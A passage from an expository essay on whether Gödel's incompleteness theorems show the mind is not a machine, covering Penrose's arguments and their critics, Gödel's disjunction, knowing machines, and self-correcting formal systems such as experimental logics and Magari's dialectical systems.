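A mechanist can hardly object to idealisation as such, since Turing machines are idealised too. As Krajewski points out, a Turing machine has unlimited memory and may have more instructions than there are particles in the universe. It also never breaks down. If we ignore the faults and limits of real computers, it seems fair to ignore people's slips, tiredness and deaths as well.

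Wright (1995), in *Intuitionists are not Turing machines*, defines the idealisation by saying that people can establish an arithmetical statement "in principle" if they could establish it in practice after some finite extension of their actual capacities, with no new faculty added. He defines what machines can do in principle in the same way. On this definition, human beings can in principle survey any formal system of arithmetic, however large, and carry out Gödel's construction for it.

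People's own corrections also help to justify leaving their slips out of the model. If the bookkeeper adds the figures again, she will probably get 105721 and cross out her first answer. Kripke's sceptic would ask why the second answer should count for more than the first. She can reply that her checks keep giving 105721, while her slips give a different wrong answer each time.

These arguments make a good case for ignoring errors of functioning, but not errors of conclusion. Turing's machine that only types "0 = 1" functions correctly, but what it types is false. An idealised Frege who never lost his place in a proof would still have the axiom that made his system inconsistent.

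But an idealised Frege would also have more time, which is the best reason to expect an idealised reasoner to do better than a real one. Every contradiction has a finite proof, so with his capacities extended far enough, Frege would have found the contradiction without Russell's help. If he kept searching and gave up an axiom whenever he found a contradiction, he would eventually abandon any contradictory set of axioms. So an idealised reasoner doesn't have to start out consistent, as long as it can get rid of its contradictions.

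This isn't enough for step 6. After any finite extension there may be a contradiction that the reasoner hasn't reached yet, and each repair may introduce a new one, so it never learns that it has removed them all. The search also removes only contradictions, so a reasoner that started with the axioms of PA* could search forever without finding anything to withdraw, even though one of its axioms is false.

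## Can mistakes be set aside to leave claims beyond doubt?

An idealised reasoner that keeps removing contradictions never learns that it has removed the last one. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose tried to avoid this problem by considering only the claims that mathematicians hold "unassailably", meaning those they regard as proved beyond doubt. He accepted that mathematicians make mistakes, but considered the mistakes correctable. He then tried to show that no computer program could produce exactly the unassailable claims. If he is right, human understanding includes something that no computation can reproduce, and Penrose thought physicists would need a radically new theory to explain it.

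He also restricted the claims to what he calls P-sentences, each of which states that a particular computation never stops. For any formal system F, Con(F) amounts to a P-sentence, as does every other universal claim about a property that a machine can check. In a reply to nine critics of the book, Penrose (1996) explains that his argument needs F to be sound only for P-sentences. This requirement is modest, because any consistent system that includes Robinson arithmetic meets it, even PA* with its false axiom.

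### Which claims are beyond doubt?

McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, asks what marks a claim as unassailable in mathematical practice. Publication in a good journal isn't enough. In 1879 A. B. Kempe published a proof that four colours suffice for any map, and Percy Heawood pointed out the flaw only eleven years later. Even a hundred years without correction wouldn't be enough, because some errors last longer.

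Penrose replies that Kempe's error was correctable and that his attempt supplied an important ingredient of Appel and Haken's 1976 proof. Kempe's theorem was also true, so the people who believed it didn't believe a false P-sentence. But they accepted the faulty step along with the sound ones, so their confidence didn't show which steps were sound. Frege was just as confident of his axiom. Penrose suggests that mathematicians have become more cautious since then. McDermott takes this to imply that Frege knew deep down that his axiom was doubtful, though he admits that this is a caricature.

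McDermott complains that Penrose wants unassailability to be both informal and guaranteed accurate. Penrose accepts the description. He argues that if the guarantee were a computation whose rules mathematicians could see to be sound, they could also see that its Gödel sentence is true, which the computation can't establish. He concludes that what mathematicians can guarantee goes beyond any such computation.

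This assumes that mathematicians have such a guarantee. Penrose writes that they can "normally" tell, given enough time and perseverance, whether their arguments are correct. But his argument requires that they can always tell, because one false P-sentence among the unassailable claims would contradict simple arithmetic and make the whole system inconsistent.

### Robots that star their claims

Penrose tried out his strategy on imaginary robots that had learned mathematics. Such a robot's program may be too complicated for anyone to understand, as may a human mathematician's, if mathematicians have one. But people would know the procedures they had used to build the robot, such as training neural networks or letting robots evolve in simulated surroundings, so Penrose reasoned about those procedures instead.

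The robots do mathematics much as people do, and put a star on the claims they consider unassailable. Occasionally they star a false one. Penrose wanted a mechanical filter that would remove every such error, and McDermott reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. When a robot stars a false claim, chance is at least partly to blame, either inside the robot or in its surroundings.
2. In principle, one program could simulate all the possible robots in all their possible surroundings, since there are only finitely many combinations.
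3. The simulated robots vote on each starred claim. If their errors are rare and independent, the majority will almost never be wrong.
4. With infinitely many claims, an error might still get through, so the filter considers only claims up to a certain length.

Taking the majority view of even three robots reduces error. If each is wrong about a claim 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, at least two of them are wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time.

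McDermott tidied up the rest of the argument. Suppose we ask a community of mathematicians whether various programs ever stop. For questions up to 100 symbols long, they have 500 years to answer and another 500 to look for errors, and longer questions get more time. We count an answer as reliable if they still stand by it at the end, and we suppose that no wrong answer ever survives. If a computer can simulate these mathematicians, we can write a program Q that does the following when given the description of a program:

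1. It works out all the reliable answers to questions up to some fixed length.
2. It derives the logical consequences of those answers, one after another.
3. It stops if it derives that the program it was given never stops when run on its own description.

Now give Q its own description. If Q stopped, it would have derived from reliable answers that it never stops, which would be false. So Q never stops, and the reliable answers don't include this fact. (The question about Q has to fall within the length limit. We can arrange this because the limit appears in Q only as a number, and raising it to a million takes just seven digits.)

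McDermott accepts this proof and calls it ingenious. The proof shows that any procedure reliable in this sense misses a truth. Penrose's argument also requires the mathematicians to be able to see that truth themselves, which they could do only if they knew that the filter never fails.

They would have good reason to doubt it. Voting removes random errors, but a false principle that all the robots share would win every vote. Robots built by the same procedure might well share one, as generations of pupils have shared the smaller-from-larger bug. McDermott adds that the simulation would have to include the robots' colleagues, and perhaps the teachers who first interested them in mathematics. He imagines billions of simulated universes, in which it would be hard even to find the mathematicians, let alone check that they used stars as intended.

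Penrose answered that if mechanists appeal to errors to escape his argument, there must be a kind of "conspiracy" that prevents any computation from weeding out the errors in a finite set of claims. But for any finite set there is a program that removes the errors, because a programmer could include a list of them. Nobody may be able to know which list is correct, however, and the list could make the program so long that the question about it exceeds the length limit.

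In the book's "fantasy dialogue", a robot called MJC learns how its makers built it and works through the Gödelian argument. It refuses to give up its belief that it never stars a falsehood, concludes that God must have used the chance elements in its construction to give it a divine algorithm, and goes mad. McDermott thought the robot could have avoided this by admitting that it must very occasionally make mistakes. Penrose replied that he had made MJC arrogant for the sake of the story, and had left most of his treatment of errors out of the dialogue because it was so complicated.

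### Suppose I am F

The simpler of Penrose's two arguments resembles Lucas's. Its conclusion is that mathematicians don't find truths by an algorithm they can know to be sound. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, agrees but sees no threat to mechanism, because the algorithm might be a simulation of an entire brain, far too complex for anyone to tell whether it is sound. Hilary Putnam objected in a 1995 review of Penrose's book that the algorithm might be too long to survey.

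Penrose found it hard to believe that mathematicians follow an unfathomable algorithm, when they seem to understand what they are doing. But people can easily follow a proof without understanding how their brains do it. A child can check that 7 + 5 = 12 without knowing anything about neurons.

The second argument, which Penrose calls his "central new argument", avoids this objection because nobody has to examine F. The speaker is an idealised mathematician, and "I am F" is short for "F captures all the methods of mathematical proof that are humanly accessible".

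1. Suppose that I am F.
2. Then F is sound, because whatever I hold unassailably is true.
3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. We are supposing that this axiom is true, and adding a truth to a sound system leaves it sound, so F′ is sound.
4. So G(F′), the Gödel sentence of F′, is true, and F′ doesn't prove it.
5. I have now established "If I am F, then G(F′)" beyond doubt.
6. If I am F, then F proves everything I can establish, including the conditional in step 5. Since F′ also has the axiom "I am F", it proves G(F′).
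7. Steps 4 and 6 contradict each other, so I am not F.

Since F could be any formal system, Penrose concludes that no formal system captures human mathematical reasoning.

Lucas had to know that the machine's system was consistent. In Penrose's argument, the speaker infers that F is sound just from supposing "I am F". Chalmers thought this made the argument much stronger than its predecessors, and that most of Penrose's critics had missed it. Chalmers's summary starts from "I know that I am F", so it would show only that nobody can find out which system they are. Penrose insisted that "I am F" is enough, which would show that nobody is such a system, even without knowing it.

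### Contradictions without machines

To establish the conditional in step 5 beyond doubt, I must also be certain of step 2, that everything I hold unassailably is true. Chalmers argued, following a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, that this certainty alone leads to a contradiction, even if I am not a machine.

Gödel's method of self-reference gives us a sentence N that is true exactly when I don't accept N. ("Accept" here means "hold unassailably".) Then:

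1. If I accepted N, I would accept that I don't accept N, since N amounts to that. I would also be aware that I do accept N. So I would accept a contradiction.
2. I can follow step 1, so I accept "If I accept N, then I accept a contradiction".
3. I am certain that I accept no contradictions, so I conclude that I don't accept N.
4. That conclusion amounts to N. So I now accept N, and by step 1 I accept a contradiction.

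The derivation, which adapts a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, assumes that I know some arithmetic, can draw simple inferences, and am aware of what I accept, but not that a program could produce my beliefs. Chalmers therefore thinks Penrose rejected the wrong assumption. In his view, we can avoid the contradiction in Penrose's argument by giving up certainty about our own soundness, and keep the possibility that we are machines.

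McCullough (1995), in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. Probes in a woman's brain read her beliefs and flash a light marked "yes" or "no" to show how she would answer a question. The experimenter asks her, "Will the 'no' light flash?" If she believes that it won't, it flashes, and if she believes that it will, the "yes" light flashes instead, so she is wrong either way. So if all her beliefs are true, neither light flashes and the correct answer is "no". But if she reasons that all her beliefs are true and that the answer must therefore be "no", she makes a mistake, and thinking harder wouldn't help her.

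McCullough also constructs a system that no program can reproduce, by adding every true sentence of arithmetic to the axioms of set theory. This system can still define what it proves, so if it is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. A mind that goes beyond computation could therefore face the same limit, as long as mathematics can describe it. McCullough argues that if Penrose's reasoning worked, it would rule out any mathematical theory of the mind, including the new physics that Penrose hoped for.

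Penrose replied that mathematicians do trust their methods of proof, and that this trust leads to contradiction only if those methods apply to sentences of every kind. He described a reasoner B that asserts a P-sentence if and only if it is true. No program could do this, because it would then be able to decide whether any given computation stops. B can privately think that all its assertions are true without contradiction, because a sentence like N isn't a P-sentence and B never asserts it.

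B shows that a reasoner can trust its own assertions without contradicting itself. But Stern (2018) points out in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* that the same restriction damages Penrose's new argument. "I am F" is not a sentence of arithmetic, and neither is the conditional in step 5. If my guarantee covers only arithmetic, it doesn't cover everything F′ proves, so step 3 fails. It also doesn't entitle me to count the conditional as unassailable, so step 5 fails too.

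Penrose might reply that the robots still assert only P-sentences, some of them on the hypothesis that they are F. But we can rely on those assertions only if we can rely on the robots' conditionals beginning "If we are F", and those conditionals are not P-sentences.

### Formal versions of the new argument

Stern also wrote the argument out in symbols to see what it needs. One version uses two principles about what an ideal mathematician can prove:

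- If the mathematician can prove A, then A is true.
- Once we have proved A, we may add that the mathematician can prove A.

With these two principles, every step of the argument is valid. But John Myhill and Richard Montague had shown in the early 1960s that the principles, though they look harmless, contradict each other in any theory that includes Robinson arithmetic and treats "can prove" as a property of sentences. Since anything follows from a contradiction, anyone who accepts both principles can also prove that they *are* F.

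Peter Koellner proposed a version that adds the notion of truth, and Stern found that it needs further principles to work. These are inconsistent too, and remain so when Stern restricts some of them to sentences that don't mention truth. Stern concludes that Penrose relies on a naive notion of truth, the kind that leads to the paradox of "This sentence is not true".

Stern found a consistent theory that refutes "I am F" for every F that includes classical logic. Let L be the sentence "L is not true". In this theory, neither L nor not-L is true, and an "or" sentence is true only if at least one of its parts is, so "L or not-L" is not true. But classical logic proves "L or not-L", so if I am F, I can prove it too. Since everything I can prove is true, "L or not-L" must then be true, which is a contradiction.

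Stern finds this argument unconvincing because it depends on an odd feature of the theory. It also has little to do with machines. All it assumes about F is that F includes classical logic, so it would equally rule out a non-mechanical mind that accepted classical logic. Stern reports that in the theory of truth Koellner examined, one can neither prove nor refute that the mind surpasses every machine.

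### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture to the American Mathematical Society. He argued that at least one of the following must hold:

- No machine can produce exactly the mathematics that the human mind can prove.
- Some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no proof the human mind could conceive would settle them.

To prove this, suppose that a machine lists exactly the sentences of arithmetic that an idealised mind can prove, and that all of them are true. By the first incompleteness theorem, the list leaves out some true sentence. It also leaves out that sentence's negation, because the negation is false. So the idealised mind can neither prove nor refute the sentence.

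The theorem doesn't tell us which alternative holds, and both may. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, explains that Gödel believed the first and rejected the second, but didn't think he could prove either. He expected a proof that the mind is not a machine once someone resolved the paradoxes that arise when concepts like truth and provability apply to themselves. Stern found these same paradoxes in Penrose's argument.

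Gödel also allowed that the mind might be equivalent to a machine that can't fully understand its own workings. Someone might even come across the program, without being able to prove that everything it produced was true. Penrose granted that this is logically possible but found it far-fetched, because such a program would have to handle mathematics well beyond standard set theory, which our remote ancestors had no use for. He thought it more likely that natural selection had favoured a general ability to understand, which he took to be non-computational. A mechanist can accept that selection favoured a general ability and suppose that it is computational, since its usefulness to our ancestors isn't evidence either way.

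### Machines that know they are machines

Paul Benacerraf reached a related conclusion in 1967, in a reply to Lucas. He argued that Gödel's theorems don't stop me from being a machine, but that if I am one, I may be unable to know which. William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson later made this precise. They used formal systems that combine arithmetic with the expression "I know that", where to know something means, roughly, to be able to prove it by any correct means. Koellner lists the principles for this expression:

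- I know every truth of classical logic.
- If I know A and know "if A then B", then I know B.
- If I know A, then A is true.
- If I know A, then I know that I know A.

I also know each of these principles. No real person meets these conditions, but Koellner grants them to give opponents of mechanism as much as possible to work with.

The order of the words "I know" and "some machine" is decisive. For example, I can know that some ticket will win a lottery without knowing which one.

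| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| I am some machine | Consistent with the principles (Reinhardt, 1985) |
| There is a particular machine that I know I am | Inconsistent with them (Reinhardt, 1985) |
| I know that I am some machine | Consistent with them (Carlson, 2000) |

The second claim leads to a contradiction. Suppose I know that machine M produces exactly what I know. I also know that whatever I know is true, so I know that M never produces a contradiction. M must then produce the sentence stating that M is consistent. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent machine that can do enough arithmetic doesn't produce that sentence.

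Carlson's machine avoids the problem because it doesn't know which program it has. It knows that it doesn't know any contradictions, but it can't turn this into a statement about the output of a particular program. It also avoids Chalmers's contradiction, because in these systems "I know that" attaches to a sentence the way "not" does, and the grammar doesn't allow a self-referential sentence like N.

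Penrose's new argument needs a richer language that can refer to everything F′ proves, including sentences about what I know. For Lucas's kind of argument, though, Koellner thinks it is settled that no proof from these principles can show that the mind surpasses every machine.

"Know" here means something close to mathematical proof. If neuroscientists examined my brain and told me which program it ran, I might have excellent evidence that they were right. As Chalmers points out, I would then be using outside information, and a machine could also learn facts from outside that it couldn't prove by itself.

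### Reasoners that need not be consistent

Gödel's disjunction and the results of Reinhardt and Carlson all concern a mind whose mathematics contains no errors. Charlesworth (2016), in *A Theorem about Computationalism and "Absolute" Truth*, wanted a version for reasoners that make mistakes, and called it the COAT theorem, for "Computationalism-impossible Or 'Absolute' Truth". The theorem treats an "agent" as a mathematical function that gives at most one answer to each question, right or wrong. If a person gives several answers, only the first counts.

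A simple adaptation of Gödel's disjunction would be that either no program can simulate the agent, or there is some truth that the agent never accepts. But this is false of an agent that answers "true" to everything. It is easy to simulate, and it accepts every truth along with every falsehood. Charlesworth therefore makes the agent choose between two opposite statements about a program, that it eventually stops and that it never does. The theorem is that at least one of the following holds for every agent:

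1. No program can exactly simulate the agent's answers.
2. There is a program for which the agent can't choose the true statement.

The proof extends Turing's argument about a machine that always answers. If both alternatives were false, a machine could simulate the agent and correctly decide whether any given program stops, which is impossible. A mechanical method can also turn an exact simulation of the agent into a question that the agent will answer wrongly or not at all.

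Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, emphasises that one mistake doesn't commit an agent to any others. Someone might deny that 18 + 25 = 43 and still get other sums right. So the theorem applies to people who make mistakes, and it shows that their mistakes don't help with questions of this kind. A machine that makes mistakes may be able to print its own Gödel sentence, but it still can't always choose correctly between "stops" and "never stops".

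The theorem is much less informative about whether people are machines. Charlesworth himself says that the second alternative is true of a rock, which never answers. It is also true of every actual person, because some programs are too long to read in a lifetime. Charlesworth notes that a rational person's degrees of confidence in the two alternatives must add up to at least 100 per cent. But we can already be almost certain of the second, so this requirement barely constrains our confidence in the first.

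## What changes when a system can withdraw what it has asserted?

In Charlesworth's theorem, only an agent's first answer to each question counts. But people withdraw answers, and a program can too. In 1957 Hartley Rogers proposed a machine that adopts unproved sentences as extra axioms and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Such a machine makes mistakes and corrects them, so it resembles a working mathematician more closely than a fixed list of axioms does. Lucas thought Gödel's theorem would still rule it out as a model of the mind.

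### Rogers's machine

As Lucas describes the proposal, the machine has ordinary axioms and rules, but it occasionally adopts as a new axiom a sentence that it has neither proved nor refuted. It might add Fermat's last theorem, for instance, or Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), both unproved at the time. If the new axiom leads to a contradiction, the machine drops it and adds its negation instead. In this way the machine could come to assert truths that its original axioms don't prove, perhaps including their Gödel sentence.

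Lucas replied that the machine needs a rule for choosing what to adopt, and that the obvious rules fail. It can't adopt every sentence that its axioms leave undecided, because it would then adopt both the Gödel sentence and its negation. It could adopt whichever of the two it comes to first, but that might be the negation. No contradiction would follow, so the machine would keep a false axiom permanently, as PA* does. Lucas thought this disqualified the machine as a model of the mind. His objection is strange, since people also have false beliefs that never lead them into contradiction.

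Lucas then argued more generally that a machine won't look intelligent if it chooses at random, and that if it follows definite rules, we can construct a Gödel sentence for it, even if it accepts its new axioms only provisionally. In a note, he adds that this works as long as a machine can list the additional axioms. A machine can list every axiom that Rogers's machine ever adopts, but it may be unable to list the ones that Rogers's machine never drops.

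### Rejecting the longer proof

Lucas also considered machines that keep their contradictory axioms and suppress the contradictions. One such machine rejects the longer proof whenever it has proved both a sentence and its negation. Another ranks its axioms and rules, and when a proof leads to a contradiction, it rejects the lowest-ranked axiom or rule used in that proof.

He called these devices stop-rules and found them arbitrary. Modus ponens is the step from A and "if A then B" to B. A machine with a stop-rule would take this step in one argument and refuse it in another, just because a contradiction would follow. Lucas said that people try out doubtful axioms too, but reject the faulty ones altogether. (The physicists who used Bohr's model of the atom are an exception.)

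Rosser's definition of provability makes the first stop-rule exact, using code numbers instead of lengths. A proof counts only if no proof of the opposite sentence has a smaller code number. (The opposite of S is not-S, and the opposite of not-S is S.) We say that a formal system F "Rosser-proves" a sentence if F has a proof of it that counts.

PA can prove that F never Rosser-proves both S and not-S:

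1. If F doesn't prove both of them in the ordinary sense, there is nothing to show. So suppose it does.
2. Let a be the smallest number that codes a proof of S, and b the smallest that codes a proof of not-S. These numbers differ, because a proof has only one last line.
3. If a is smaller than b, then every proof of not-S has a code larger than a, so F doesn't Rosser-prove not-S.
4. If b is smaller than a, then F doesn't Rosser-prove S, for the same reason.

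*Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) calls a sentence "safe" if a system doesn't both prove and refute it, so one way to express consistency is to say that every sentence is safe. PA proves this about the filtered version of every formal system, including PA itself.

This is not very reassuring, because the proof doesn't depend on what F's axioms are. Suppose F is PA with "0 = 1" as an extra axiom. The filter lets through only one of "0 = 1" and "0 is not 1", and which one depends on how we number the proofs. If F is consistent, the filter removes nothing. But although PA proves that its own filtered version is consistent, it can't prove that this version still contains every theorem of PA, because it could then prove Con(PA).

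Lucas's complaint about modus ponens also holds under this definition. If F is inconsistent and has classical logic, it proves every sentence and its negation, and the filter keeps exactly one of the two. A machine can find out which by searching for the first proof of either. If the remaining sentences included Robinson arithmetic and were closed under logical consequence, they would form a consistent and complete system that a machine can list, which Gödel's first theorem rules out. So either some of Robinson arithmetic is missing, or the filter has kept the premises of a valid inference and removed its conclusion.

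In 1960, Solomon Feferman published a construction like the stop-rule that ranks axioms. He lists the axioms of PA, and an axiom counts only if no contradiction follows from it together with the axioms before it. PA can prove that the axioms that count are consistent, because a contradiction would use only finitely many of them, and the last of these in the list would count only if there were no contradiction up to that point. If PA is consistent, all its axioms count, so Feferman has described the axioms of PA in a way that lets PA prove them consistent. PA also proves for each axiom that it counts, but not that they all do.

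For an arbitrary list of axioms, no finite search can establish that an axiom counts, so a machine can only accept the axiom for now and withdraw it if it finds a contradiction.

### Answers that settle down

In 1965 Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold each published a theory of programs that may change their answers. A program computes an answer "in the limit" if it changes its output only finitely many times and its final output is correct.

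Consistency is a simple example, which Godziszewski, in *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge*, describes roughly as follows:

1. Answer "consistent".
2. Generate the system's proofs one after another.
3. If a contradiction turns up, change the answer to "inconsistent" and stop.

This program changes its answer at most once, and its final answer is correct for every formal system. But if the system is consistent, the program never reaches a point where it could report that its answer is final. The same is true of learners in Gold's theory of learning. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) explains that a successful learner eventually keeps one correct rule, without necessarily knowing when it has reached that point.

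A program that may change its answers can also answer every question of the form "Will this program ever print 'Yes'?" It answers "No", runs that program, and switches to "Yes" if the program prints "Yes". The argument that any machine must get some of these questions wrong, or leave them unanswered, used a program D that does the opposite of what the machine M answers. If M answers "No", D prints "Yes", and M can then change its answer to "Yes". D can't wait for M's final answer, because nothing marks an answer as final.

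Some tasks are impossible even in the limit. Gold showed that no program can learn every computable sequence of 0s and 1s, where learning a sequence means settling on a correct rule for it. For any learner, we can construct a computable sequence that it cannot learn. We add 0s until the learner's current rule predicts another 0, then add a 1 instead, and repeat. If at some stage the learner never predicts another 0, the sequence continues with 0s for ever and the learner fails to learn it. Otherwise we refute its rules again and again, and it never settles on a correct one.

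### Experimental logics

Jeroslow (1975), in *Experimental logics and Δ⁰₂-theories*, applied this idea to systems of axioms. In an experimental logic, a fixed program adds and removes axioms, and perhaps rules, as time goes on. Hájek (1977), in *Experimental logics and Π⁰₃ theories*, reduces the definition to a single relation that a machine can check, namely that the program accepts a given sentence at a given time. The other definitions follow from this one:

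- A sentence is recurring if the program accepts it at infinitely many times.
- A sentence is stable if there is a time from which the program always accepts it.
- The logic is convergent if every recurring sentence is stable.

Jeroslow defined the theorems as the recurring sentences. In a convergent logic, the recurring sentences are also the stable ones, so the theorems are the sentences the program keeps asserting in the long run. An ordinary formal system is the special case in which the program never withdraws anything.

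A sentence can be recurring without being stable. Suppose a reasoner is given an infinite list of programs and doesn't know that they all eventually stop. It asserts that program 1 never stops, and infers that some program on the list never stops. When program 1 stops, the reasoner withdraws both claims, asserts that program 2 never stops, and infers the general claim again. As this continues down the list, the reasoner changes its mind only once about each program, but keeps withdrawing and reasserting the general claim forever. Godziszewski compares recurring sentences to conjectures that mathematicians keep trying to justify, and stable sentences to those they have proved.

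The theorems of a convergent logic need not form a set that a machine can list. For example, a program could accept every sentence of the form "Program P never stops" and withdraw it if P stops. In the long run, it would keep exactly the true sentences of this form. If a machine could list those sentences, it could also determine whether any given program stops by running the program while checking the list, since eventually either the program would stop or its sentence would appear on the list. Turing proved that no machine can do this for every program.

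Gödel's original theorem doesn't apply directly to an experimental logic, because it concerns systems whose theorems a machine can list. The axioms that the program accepts at any one time do form an ordinary formal system with its own Gödel sentence, but the program may accept that sentence later.

### Jeroslow's theorem

Jeroslow proved that experimental logics have a similar limitation. If a convergent experimental logic is consistent, includes every theorem of PA, and is closed under logical consequence, then it omits some true sentence of the form "every number has property P", where a machine can check whether any given number has P.

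Godziszewski gives a short proof, which we can rearrange as follows. Suppose that H proves every true universal sentence, where "proves" means "keeps asserting in the long run". Gödel's method of self-reference gives us a sentence D that is true exactly when H doesn't prove D, and H proves this equivalence. Because H is convergent, one of these two statements must be true:

- There is a time from which H always accepts D.
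- There is a time from which H never accepts D.

Whichever statement is true, it is true because of some particular time t. "From time t on, H always accepts D" is a universal sentence, since a machine can check what H accepts at each time, and so is the version with "never". By our supposition, H proves the universal sentence that is true, and therefore also the statement in the list that follows from it. There are two cases:

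1. If H proves D, then the first statement is true, so H proves it. This statement implies that D is false, so H also proves not-D and is inconsistent.
2. If H doesn't prove D, then the second statement is true, so H proves it. But this statement amounts to D, so H proves D after all.

Both cases are impossible, so H misses at least one true universal sentence.

The theorem requires closure under logical consequence. The program that accepts "Program P never stops" until P stops is convergent, and it misses no truths of that form. But if we add Peano arithmetic and let the program draw conclusions, it will also infer sentences like "Some program on this list never stops", and may keep accepting and withdrawing them forever.

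Godziszewski shows that this problem arises even if we add to PA only the universal sentences that PA leaves undecided. All of these are true, since PA refutes every false universal sentence, so together with PA they imply every true universal sentence. He concludes that a program can't learn undecidable sentences, and that this explains why people find them so hard. But a program can learn in the limit which universal sentences PA leaves undecided, by assuming that each one is undecided until it finds a proof or a counterexample. No program can learn the set of everything that follows from PA and these sentences.

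### Is Lucas right about self-correcting machines?

Lucas wrote that a "fallible but self-correcting machine would still be subject to Goedel's results". Jeroslow's theorem supports him if the machine is convergent and consistent, includes PA, and accepts the logical consequences of what it accepts. Any such machine misses at least one truth.

But Lucas also has to say which truth it is. For an ordinary formal system, Gödel gave a standard procedure for constructing the sentence from the axioms. Jeroslow's proof gives only an infinite list of candidates: for each time t, "From time t on, H always accepts D" and "From time t on, H never accepts D". To identify a true one, Lucas would have to know whether H will keep asserting D in the long run, and from what time.

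No mechanical procedure can find a missing truth for every machine of this kind. Suppose there were one, which took a machine's program and returned a true universal sentence that the machine misses. We could then build a machine that does the following:

1. It starts with the axioms of PA and applies the procedure to its own program.
2. It adds the sentence that the procedure returns to its axioms.
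3. It withdraws that sentence if it finds a counterexample.

If the sentence is true, the machine keeps it, so the procedure hasn't found a truth that the machine lacks. If the sentence is false, the procedure has failed to return a truth. Either way, the machine ends up with PA and at most one true addition, so it meets all of Jeroslow's conditions and the procedure should have worked. An ordinary formal system with its own Gödel sentence as an axiom would be inconsistent, but this machine avoids that problem because it can withdraw the sentence.

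If Lucas replied that a mind might find the missing truth without following a mechanical procedure, he would be assuming what he was trying to prove, that minds can do something machines can't. The result also weakens his 1968 position that a rational agent produces a series of formal systems and that no one could formalise the principle behind the series. An experimental logic is a program that produces such a series, and the Gödelian argument doesn't rule out that a mind is such a program.

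### Proving one's own consistency in the long run

We can turn Feferman's construction into an experimental logic. The program has a list of the axioms of PA. At time t, it looks through the first t possible proofs and keeps the longest initial part of the list, up to t axioms, from which it has found no contradiction. It accepts whatever it has derived from the axioms it keeps.

PA can prove that the long-run theorems of this program are consistent, without assuming that PA itself is consistent. Suppose the program kept asserting both S and not-S forever. Their proofs would use only finitely many axioms, all of which the program would keep forever. But those axioms lead to a contradiction, so the program would eventually find it and drop at least one of them.

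If PA is consistent, the program never has to drop an axiom, and its long-run theorems are exactly those of PA. They therefore include the sentence stating that the program's long-run theorems are consistent. In this sense, the program proves its own consistency, which Lucas said no consistent machine could do.

This doesn't conflict with Gödel's second theorem, because the sentence isn't Con(PA). To derive Con(PA) from it, the program would have to prove that it will never drop an axiom, and it can't. It proves that it will eventually remove any contradiction, not that its present axioms are consistent, and it can't determine how long that removal might take. PA could prove the same about a program that started with Frege's axioms, which are inconsistent.

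In his thesis, *Truth and Proof in the Long Run*, Kaså (2017) examines what such systems contribute to the debate about mechanism and about whether reasoners can know their own consistency. In a 2012 article included in the thesis, he found Lucas's and Penrose's arguments unpersuasive, but also doubted that experimental logics do much to explain how a reasoner could know that it is consistent. The doubt seems justified. People who claim to know they are consistent usually mean that their present beliefs don't conflict, but Frege could have proved that his mistakes would disappear in the long run without finding any of them.

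### Magari's dialectical systems

Experimental logics can revise their axioms in any mechanical way. In the 1970s, the Italian logician Roberto Magari described a more specific method, intended as a model of how a mathematician, or a whole mathematical community, develops a theory by trial and error. His "dialectical systems" have a list of sentences to propose and a method of deriving consequences, which come to light gradually. Amidei, Andrews and colleagues, in *Trial and Error Mathematics*, set out the procedure. At each stage, the system does one of two things:

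- If it has found no contradiction, it accepts the next sentence on the list.
- If it has found one, it looks for the shortest initial part of the list whose accepted sentences yield a contradiction. It rejects the last sentence in that part, and proposes all the later sentences again.

Suppose the list consists of Lewis's three beliefs about Princeton, in the order "the street runs east–west", "the railway runs north–south" and "the two are parallel", and that the system's rules include a compass reading. The system accepts all three beliefs, finds the contradiction and rejects the third. Later it discovers that the first conflicts with the compass reading, so it rejects the first and proposes the other two again. These no longer lead to a contradiction, so the system accepts "the two are parallel" again.

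If we write 1 for "accepted" and 0 for "rejected", the system's opinions go from 111 to 110 and then to 011, which are 7, 6 and 3 in binary. Every rejection makes the number smaller, because it changes a 1 to a 0 and can restore 1s only further to the right. So the system can make at most 7 rejections among its first three sentences, and at most 1,023 among its first ten. It therefore settles on an opinion about each sentence, though nobody may be able to tell when it has.

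The order of the list determines which sentence the system rejects when a contradiction appears. Lewis kept the belief that the street and the railway were parallel, and gave up the other two. Andrews and San Mauro (2025), in *Comparing Dialectical Systems*, treat the order as a ranking of how unwilling the reasoner is to give up each sentence. They take this idea, called "epistemic entrenchment", from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson's theory of belief revision. In that theory, a reasoner restores consistency in a single step. No machine can do this in general, because it can't always tell whether its beliefs are consistent. A dialectical system instead revises its beliefs when a contradiction appears. But Amidei and colleagues say that entrenchment has to do with how much a belief explains, which a position on a list captures only to some extent.

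A machine like Rogers's can be modelled as a dialectical system whose list contains every sentence of arithmetic and which derives consequences using classical logic and the axioms of PA. Amidei and colleagues show that if such a system is consistent, then for each sentence it ends up accepting either the sentence or its negation, but not both. Its long-run theorems are therefore consistent and complete, which Gödel's first theorem rules out for an ordinary formal system that includes PA.

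But Jeroslow's theorem still applies, so the system misses some true universal sentence and, being complete, must accept its false negation. Lucas warned that a machine that adopts whichever comes first, a sentence or its negation, might choose the wrong one. In fact, it must do so at least once. For example, if the negation of Con(PA) is first on the list, the system keeps it forever. Putting Con(PA) first prevents that mistake, but the system will still accept some other false sentence.

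Rejecting a sentence outright can be wasteful. "All prime numbers are odd" is false because of the number 2, but "All prime numbers greater than 2 are odd" is true. Amidei, Pianigiani and colleagues (2016), in *Trial and Error Mathematics I*, therefore introduced systems that can also replace a sentence when they find a counterexample, which they thought was closer to how mathematicians actually work. Later work compared three types of system:

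| Type of system | Response to a contradiction | Response to a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Dialectical | Removes the sentence | None |
| p-dialectical | None | Replaces the sentence |
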